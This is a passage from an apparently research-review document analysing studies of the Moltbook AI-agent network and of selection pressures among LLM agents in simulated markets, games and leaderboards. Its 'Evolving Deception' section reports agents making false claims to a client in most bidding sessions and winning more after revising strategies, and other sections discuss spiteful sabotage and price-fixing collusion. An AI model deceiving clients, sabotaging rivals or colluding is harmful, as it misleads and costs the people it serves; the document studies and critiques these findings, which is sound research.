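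The number of upvotes was almost unrelated to a post's length in words (a correlation of 0.06) or whether it contained a link (0.02). Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that votes do not reflect quality, but length and links are poor measures of quality, and an ordinary correlation can miss a relationship when most posts have no votes and a few have thousands. In the same data, only 17% of posts with ten words or fewer received any engagement, compared with 85% of those with more than 500 words. Comparing votes with ratings from independent judges would be a better test.

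Of the measures, only the number of comments correlated notably with upvotes, at 0.32. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which early votes bring exposure, comments and more votes. The correlation could also arise if some posts interested agents more from the start.

Karma was heavily concentrated in a few accounts. The typical agent had 1 point, while the top five accounts together held 551,000, more than a sixth of the total. The top account had 235,000 points but only four posts. Since no post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, those four posts could have earned at most about 31,000 points. The rest must have come from comments, deleted posts or a source other than votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues believe that the leading accounts received their karma from outside the normal system.

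### Karma and followers

If karma works as a reputation, agents with more of it should attract more followers. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 between karma and follower count, while Ting and colleagues found 0.43.

A few extreme accounts could explain most of the difference. Suppose 99 agents each have karma equal to their number of followers, from 0 to 98, so the correlation is exactly 1. Adding one account with 100,000 karma and 49 followers lowers the correlation to 0.003. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the agents, would still be about 0.98.

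Zerhoudi and colleagues' data covered about 108,000 profiles, including the accounts with huge amounts of unexplained karma. Ting and colleagues studied the agents behind 3,050 posts. Their sample excluded agents that had never posted and may have missed most of the extreme accounts. It was also too small and selective to represent the whole network. Neither study's figure is a good estimate of how karma and followers are related for a typical agent.

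Other results suggest that an author's standing does matter. De Marzo and colleagues found that a post's upvotes rose with its author's karma (rank correlation 0.48) and follower count (0.46). The link with karma is partly circular, because upvotes add to karma. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' own analysis, karma was the best predictor of whether a post received any engagement, and follower count was the second best.

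Ting and colleagues interpret the correlation between karma and follower count as a sign that agents follow those that have proved reliable. But an agent with more followers also has more potential voters, so its followers could be the cause of its karma rather than the result.

### Likeness to human communities

De Marzo and colleagues found that Moltbook resembles human networks in several statistical respects. A few posts and communities attract most of the activity, and a discussion's growth slows roughly in proportion to its age, as on Twitter. Before the analysis, the researchers removed 33,578 posts that spam bots had flooded. These posts contained about half of the collected comments.

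Votes were the clearest difference. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook it has only $10^{0.79} = 6.2$ times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations:

- Large discussions might attract more downvotes, but these were only 0.31% of all votes.
- Authors with lower standing might start the larger discussions, but the pattern also appeared among authors of similar standing.
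- Votes might stop arriving before comments do, but after one day posts already had more than 98% of the votes and comments they would have after three.
- Large discussions might be more contentious, but disagreement did not reduce upvotes.

Another explanation for the shortage of votes, from Zerhoudi and colleagues, is that the instruction file told agents to comment but for a long time did not list voting as a step. This could explain why votes are rare, but not why they lag further behind in larger discussions. If every agent were half as likely to vote, small and large discussions would lose the same proportion of their upvotes.

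Agents and people can produce similar statistics for different reasons. A few posts can become very popular because agents copy one another, because some posts are much more interesting than others, or because some owners run many accounts.

### Instructions as a cause of behaviour

Agents fetch their instruction files from Moltbook, so each edit to the files is a natural experiment. Zerhoudi and colleagues found archived copies of the files and compared the week before each of six changes with the week after. For the last change, they had only four days of data from after the edit.

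| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit on comments | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts with at least one comment fell from 90% to 32% |
| 8 February | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions fell from 33 to 4 per agent |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
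| 25 February | A puzzle before publication, and looser advice on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and spam from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New checklist that includes replying and upvoting | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day, and comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8% |

They conclude that hard limits work and that advice has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. The claim about hard limits is plausible, but the figures do not isolate the effect of each change. Every agent received the new instructions at about the same time, so there was no comparison group, and the membership was changing quickly.

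The limits introduced on 8 February allowed a new agent 3 posts and 20 comments. Before the change, new agents averaged 3.8 posts and 29 other actions, mostly comments. Afterwards they averaged 3.6 posts and only 0.4 other actions, far fewer than the limits allowed. The drop may be due to a change in the kind of agents joining. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted 356,389 automated posts for creating digital tokens on 9 February, 96% of that day's total. Accounts set up for this purpose would have had little reason to comment.

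The ban on cryptocurrency promotion also looks less effective when compared with the change in other posts. Cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. These figures imply that other posts, which the ban did not affect, fell by about 79%, so most of the decline in cryptocurrency posts must have had another cause.

The change most relevant to voting came around 1 March, when a new checklist told agents to upvote every post or comment they "genuinely enjoy". Within four days, the share of comments with an upvote rose by 0.4 percentage points, while the share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. The checklist also made replying to activity on an agent's own posts the first priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%.

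Zerhoudi and colleagues split the data at 5 March, when the archive first shows the new file, but the change may have happened earlier. If it happened on 1 March, four of the seven days in the "before" period already fell under the new instructions, which would hide part of the effect. This uncertainty is a better reason for caution than their suggestion that four days may have been too short, because an agent that checked in every 30 minutes would have read the file about 190 times in four days.

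Votes became somewhat more common over time. Posts averaged 2.4 votes in the first 40 days and about 3.2 over the eight months that De Marzo and colleagues studied. The checklist may have contributed, as may the departure of most of the early agents.

### Do agents respond to upvotes?

Feng and colleagues argue that incentives shape behaviour on Moltbook too. They studied 148,335 agents during the first month and calculated what share of each agent's posts came after its most-upvoted post. They treat a share above 50% as a sign that the reward made the agent post more. The share was about 60% among agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% towards the middle of the karma ranking.

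This measure needs a comparison group, because the share is not always 50% when votes have no effect. If an agent writes $n$ posts and each is equally likely to be its most popular, the expected share after the most popular one is

$$\frac{n-1}{2n}$$

This is 25% for an agent with two posts, 35% for one with three or four, and close to 50% for one with a hundred. Agents with little karma tend to have few posts, which is enough to explain the low figure.

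Timing could produce the high figure. Attention per post fell sharply in early February, so an agent's most popular post was likely to be an early one. For example, if an agent writes ten posts and only the first seven have an audience, its most popular post is on average its fourth. The six posts after it make up 60% of the agent's posts, even if the agent ignores votes. Agents that keep posting also have more chances to earn karma, so a ranking by final karma puts many of them near the top.

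Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents wrote posts that matched their own profile descriptions less closely after their most popular post than before it. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But in a separate analysis of the same data that left out rewards, similarity also declined from an agent's first day to its seventh. The drop after a popular post may therefore be part of a general trend.

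Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used a better comparison. They divided each agent's history into blocks of posts, for example ten at a time, and identified the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest in each block. They then measured whether the next block moved towards the successful posts and away from the unsuccessful ones. If $d$ is the distance in meaning between two sets of posts, the measure is

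$$\big[d(\text{next},\text{low}) - d(\text{current},\text{low})\big] - \big[d(\text{next},\text{high}) - d(\text{current},\text{high})\big]$$

A positive value means the agent adapted in the direction of the votes. The researchers repeated the calculation after shuffling the scores within each block to show what would happen if votes had no influence. The real and shuffled results were almost identical and centred on zero, for both the meaning and the wording of the posts.

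This is stronger evidence than MoltNet's, but it concerns what agents wrote, not how often they posted. It could also miss a weak response, because more than half of all posts had no upvotes, so the "high" and "low" posts in many blocks may have had nearly the same score.

Agents may also have had little opportunity to react. Until March, the checklist did not include looking at the response to their own posts, and most had nothing to gain from karma. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' simulated marketplace likewise changed little until a note pointed out a falling score. Token creation was the clearest financial incentive on Moltbook and accounted for 57% of all posts in MoltNet's data. That incentive probably worked through the agents' owners, who could profit from the tokens and told their agents to create them.

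Random assignment could separate these causes. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to belong to people or bots. Some awards came with praise, and others with an explanation that the recipient had won a lottery. The awards encouraged users to communicate directly, but users otherwise seemed fairly resistant to this simple form of influence. To test the urn model on Moltbook, researchers could add one upvote to a random half of new posts and compare the votes that followed. They could also tell a random half of the agents to check their votes, to learn whether authors respond to votes.

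## Scores that decide which agents are kept and copied

Even if agents ignore their scores, a population can change when users drop the agents that score badly and copy those that score well. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by not telling the agents how they were doing. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, each answered one arithmetic problem a round for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each task.

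Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. Bankrupt agents left the market, and a model created each replacement by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral condition without money, two random agents left each round, and random agents supplied the prompts for their replacements. The table gives averages over ten runs.

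| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the second market, prompts that discouraged writing, such as "You are a silent calculator", kept their agents in the market and spread. Accuracy collapsed, even though the market did not reward wrong answers, because the model calculates better when it writes out its steps.

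Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, although this could be due to chance. Rewriting a prompt may tend to make an agent more thorough, so selection may not explain the whole increase from 37% to 94%. Selection clearly caused the fall to 10%, which went against that tendency.

### The replicator equation

The replicator dynamics that Tewolde and colleagues used describe selection with one equation. If type $i$ makes up a share $x_i$ of the population and earns $\pi_i$, and the average payoff is $\bar\pi$, its share changes at the rate

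$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(\pi_i - \bar\pi)$$

Suppose 60% of agents always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, the rest always defect, and partners meet at random. A cooperator earns $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$ points on average, a defector earns $0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 1 = 2.2$, and the population average is 1.6. In one step of length 1, the cooperators' share changes by $0.6 \times (1.2 - 1.6) = -0.24$, from 60% to 36%.

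With these payoffs, each step squares the cooperators' share, so it falls to 13% after the second step and below 2% after the third. Selection spreads the type with the higher payoff even when this lowers everyone's payoff, and here the average falls from 1.6 to 1.02.

Changing the rules of interaction can reverse which agents selection favors. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) measured the payoffs of language-model agents with neutral, benevolent and deceptive personas in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, then applied the replicator equation. Without communication, the neutral type was a stable end point in 86% of draws from the data, and the deceptive type in 26%. When agents could exchange messages, the benevolent type took over in 70% of draws and the deceptive type died out. Similarly, Tewolde and colleagues found that selection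 increased cooperation when contracts, mediators or repeated play made cooperation profitable.

### Rank against payoff

Suppose two agents would each earn 10 points, but one gives up 1 point to reduce the other's score by 2. It finishes with 9 points and the other with 8. It now ranks first instead of tying, so a user who keeps the higher-scoring agent will keep the one that lowered both scores.

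Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, modelled selection of this kind. In the standard equation, an agent's success depends on how its average payoff compares with everyone else's. In their version, it depends on how much the agent earned compared with the opponent it just met. If $a_{ij}$ is what type $i$ earns against type $j$, then

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i \sum_j x_j\,(a_{ij} - a_{ji})$$

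The table shows each type's payoff in the example.

| | Against a peaceful agent | Against a spiteful agent |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | 10 | 8 |
| Spiteful | 9 | 7 |

A spiteful agent earns 1 point less than a peaceful one would against the same opponent, so under the standard equation a spiteful minority of 10% shrinks to 1% in one step. Under pairwise comparison it grows to 19%, because a spiteful agent always finishes 1 point ahead of a peaceful opponent. Eventually every agent is spiteful and earns 7 points instead of 10.

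Morgan and Steiglitz also combined the two kinds of selection, giving the pairwise comparison a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. An act that lowers an agent's own score by $c$ and a rival's by $d$ then spreads if $\alpha d > c$, which in this example means $\alpha > 0.5$. A smaller weight can be enough in other games. They simulated 1,000 animals that either fought over food ("hawks") or shared it ("doves"). Hawks made up 67% of the population under standard selection and 82% when $\alpha$ was 0.1, and they replaced the doves entirely when it was 0.2.

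Pairwise comparison also removes any reward for helping both sides. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, note that comparing two players' payoffs turns any symmetric game into a zero-sum game. If both agents find a way to earn 5 points more, neither gains an advantage over the other.

Sabotage also helps an agent less when it has more rivals. An agent that gives up 1 point to take 2 points from one of ten rivals lowers the rivals' average by only 0.2, so it loses 0.8 points relative to that average. *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) makes the related point in biology that local competition favours spite. A platform that chooses winners pair by pair therefore gives agents more reason to sabotage rivals than one that compares each agent with the average of a large pool.

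### Ten generations of a donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment on selection among language-model agents. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played a version of the donation game in which no pair met twice. The donor decided how much to give, and the recipient received twice that amount. Before deciding, the donor saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the agent who received that gift had given someone else before that, and so on, up to three rounds back.

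After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own strategies, and the game began again. This continued for ten generations. If every agent always gave everything, the average agent would finish a game with 30,720 units.

The researchers ran five populations for each of three models. Average wealth rose over the generations in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet populations and fell in all five GPT-4o populations. Some Gemini 1.5 Flash populations improved for a while before cooperation collapsed.

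Starting conditions may also have mattered. Cooperation took off in three of the five Claude populations, where the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% of its resources on average. In the other two, the first generation gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity. But with only five runs, there would be a one in ten chance that the three successful populations were also the three most generous at the start, even if initial generosity had no effect.

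In another version, donors could pay any amount to take twice that amount from the recipient, the same ratio as in the example of spite. Such punishment can deter free-riders, but it can also just destroy wealth. Claude populations became richer, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents punished in 14% and became much poorer.

The experiment does not show how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models may have changed the advice in those directions regardless of which agents survived. Pilgrim and colleagues added their neutral condition to address this problem.

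Zhu and colleagues object that the donors relied on a central record and that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game with a fixed number of rounds. The second objection matters less here, because the agents did not know how many rounds there would be.

### Imitation in a larger population

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who copied one another's choice of agent. Each user picked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and told it to serve either the group or only the user. The models had written their strategies in advance as short programs. After playing, each user compared payoffs with a random peer and copied that peer's choices with a probability between 27% and 73%, depending on the difference in payoffs.

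The programs played three games. The first was the public goods game. In the second, the collective risk game, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. In the third, agents harvested a shared resource that could run out. The table shows averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total and 100% at the best.

| | Users serving the group, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Users serving the group, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
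|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. When groups are small, some happen to consist entirely of cooperative agents. Their members earn a lot, so other agents copy them.

The result in the public goods game has a second possible explanation. Each contribution doubled before the group shared it, so a contributor got back half of its contribution in a group of 4 but only 3% in a group of 64. Contributors therefore lost much less by cooperating in the small groups. Changing the group size while keeping this return constant would separate the two explanations.

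### Bidders that revise their own strategies

An agent can also rewrite its own instructions after a win or loss, without anyone replacing it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) raises the concern that if deceptive strategies outcompete cooperative ones, agents could drift toward exploitation, whatever their original goals were.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested such agents in 50 bidding scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. The first bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the second needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can meet both requirements, so each has a reason to lie.

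GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who compared each statement with the bidder's true abilities. Besides the win rate, Ying and colleagues measured the share of sessions with at least one false claim, the number of false claims per session, and the share of a bidder's turns with a false claim.

After five rounds, an agent reviewed its results and its rival's moves, then rewrote its strategy once. The table compares agents whose instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, before and after this revision. The "before" figures are the baseline for agents that do not evolve.

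| | Win rate | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 94% to 98% | 3.5 to 3.9 | 64% to 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 90% to 96% | 3.1 to 3.5 | 54% to 70% |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 40% | 86% to 90% | 3.3 to 3.6 | 36% to 48% |
| Qwen3 Max | 8% to 44% | 88% to 94% | 3.6 to 3.7 | 52% to 68% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% to 32% | 88% to 92% | 3.5 to 3.8 | 44% to 56% |
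| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 84% to 92% | 3.0 to 3.4 | 40% to 60% |

Every measure of deception rose for every model, but the agents already lied in most sessions. The number of false claims rose by only about 10% on average, while win rates rose at least fourfold, so more lying alone is unlikely to explain the extra wins. The agents may have learned which promises the client wanted to hear.

The baseline is also questionable. Its figures match those of a test in which each bidder made a single pitch. With one turn per session, the share of sessions with a false claim should equal the share of turns with one, but Qwen's figures are 88% and 52%. The win rates of the first and second bidders in that test also add up to at most 12%, although the client was told to name a winner.

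A smaller test covered ten scenarios and three models, and allowed agents to deceive. Before revising their strategies, some agents received advice to be honest and others received advice to deceive. Advice to be honest did not always make agents lose contracts. Gemini won every session after receiving it, but still made more than five false claims per session. On nine new scenarios, Gemini and Qwen won every time with the strategies they had developed under the deceptive advice, while Qwen won 67% of the time with its "honest" strategy.

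Ying and colleagues call deception evolutionarily stable, but one revision cannot establish that honest agents are unable to spread in a population of deceivers, as stability requires. The client also never found out who had lied. In a market with complaints or repeat customers, false promises would hurt the bidder later.

### What leaderboards do to models

Public leaderboards apply selection to the models themselves, because users adopt highly ranked models and developers try to match them. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) ask whether this makes models more alike. Their model has $N$ developers that divide their investment among skills such as coding and writing. Developer $i$ maximises

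$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk}) - \text{cost}_i$$

where $\theta_{ik}$ is its model's ability in category $k$, $w_k$ is the category's weight, and $\sigma$ turns a difference in ability into a chance of winning a comparison. The model assumes that developers care about their win rate and not directly about their place. Its main results also require returns on investment to diminish quickly enough.

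If all developers are equally good at improving each skill, there is an equilibrium in which they build models with identical abilities. If they have different strengths, they may specialise. In one example, two developers compete in two equally weighted categories, and each is four times as productive as the other in one of them. Each invests only in its stronger category, where it wins two thirds of comparisons. It wins one third in the other category, so it wins half overall.

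The developers would also have won half if neither had invested, so both invested without improving their position. Users still benefit, because each category now has a better model. But different strengths do not guarantee variety. In another example, two developers with very different strengths ended up with almost the same balance of abilities.

Raman and colleagues compared the theory with ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 on LM Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. The models' performance became more similar. From July 2024, the gap between the leading model and the tenth fell by 53%, and the gap between the leading model and the fiftieth fell by 66%. Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind, and a gap 10 points larger predicted 4.8 points more improvement.

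Some differences between developers lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed above or below its expected score in every quarter. For example, Cohere was consistently stronger than expected in creative writing. Use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, also became more evenly spread among developers.

Raman and colleagues conclude that competition need not make models interchangeable. However, their measure of specialisation removes each category's average, so it cannot detect a change that all developers share, such as a shift of effort from writing to coding. Specialisation also decreased later in the period. The data do not show whether leaderboards caused any of these changes, since developers could have converged by sharing methods or training data.

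### Descendants of one winner

Copying the best agents reduces variety even when every copy is slightly different. Pilgrim and colleagues traced each agent back to one of the 20 founders. By the last round, an average of 6.7 founders still had descendants in the neutral condition, compared with 5.1 in the market that punished mistakes and 1.3 in the market that charged for tokens. In eight of the ten runs of the token market, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

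Some of this loss happens by chance, since lineages die out even when replacement is random. Strong selection speeds up the loss, and the population may then cope badly with a change in the rules. If the token market also charged 500 units for each mistake, an agent with 10% accuracy that writes 160 tokens would lose an average of 510 units a round. Starting with 1,000 units, it would typically go bankrupt in the second round. Revised prompts could restore some accuracy, but users would receive many wrong answers in the meantime.

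Descendants of one winner also tend to share its mistakes, as agents built on similar models do.

### Niches, group results and hidden scores

A platform can preserve variety by keeping the best agent in each of several niches. Suppose three agents do two kinds of work:

| | Legal research | Quick summaries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 85 | 72.5 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 75 |

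If the platform copies only the agent with the highest average score, it keeps C, and clients get work that scores 75 in both legal research and summaries. If it keeps the best agent for each kind of work, it keeps A and B, and clients get work that scores 90 in legal research and 85 in summaries. The second approach works only if the platform chooses useful categories and sends each job to the right agent.

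Selecting whole groups can remove the reward for spite. In the earlier example, two peaceful agents earn 20 points together, a mixed pair earns 17, and two spiteful agents earn 14. Copying the best pair favours peaceful agents, while copying the better agent from each pair favours spiteful ones. But group selection can also protect a lazy agent with good partners. It can reward collusion, because sellers that fix prices together raise their group's profits at their customers' expense. The simulation by Willis and colleagues supports this remedy only indirectly, since its users copied individuals rather than whole groups.

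Hiding scores from agents makes deliberate manipulation harder. The bidders in *Evolving Deception*, for instance, used their results to revise their strategies. But hiding scores does not stop selection. In Pilgrim and colleagues' study, accuracy still collapsed among uninformed agents.

To prevent that collapse, the market would have to charge for mistakes as well as tokens. At the experiment's prices, an agent that is 94% accurate and writes 443 tokens per answer would pay 473 units per answer in fines and token charges, while one that is 10% accurate and writes 160 tokens would pay 610. Selection would then favour the accurate agent, but the market would have to pay it more than 473 units per answer, instead of 100, to keep it in business. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that charge for both mistakes and tokens.
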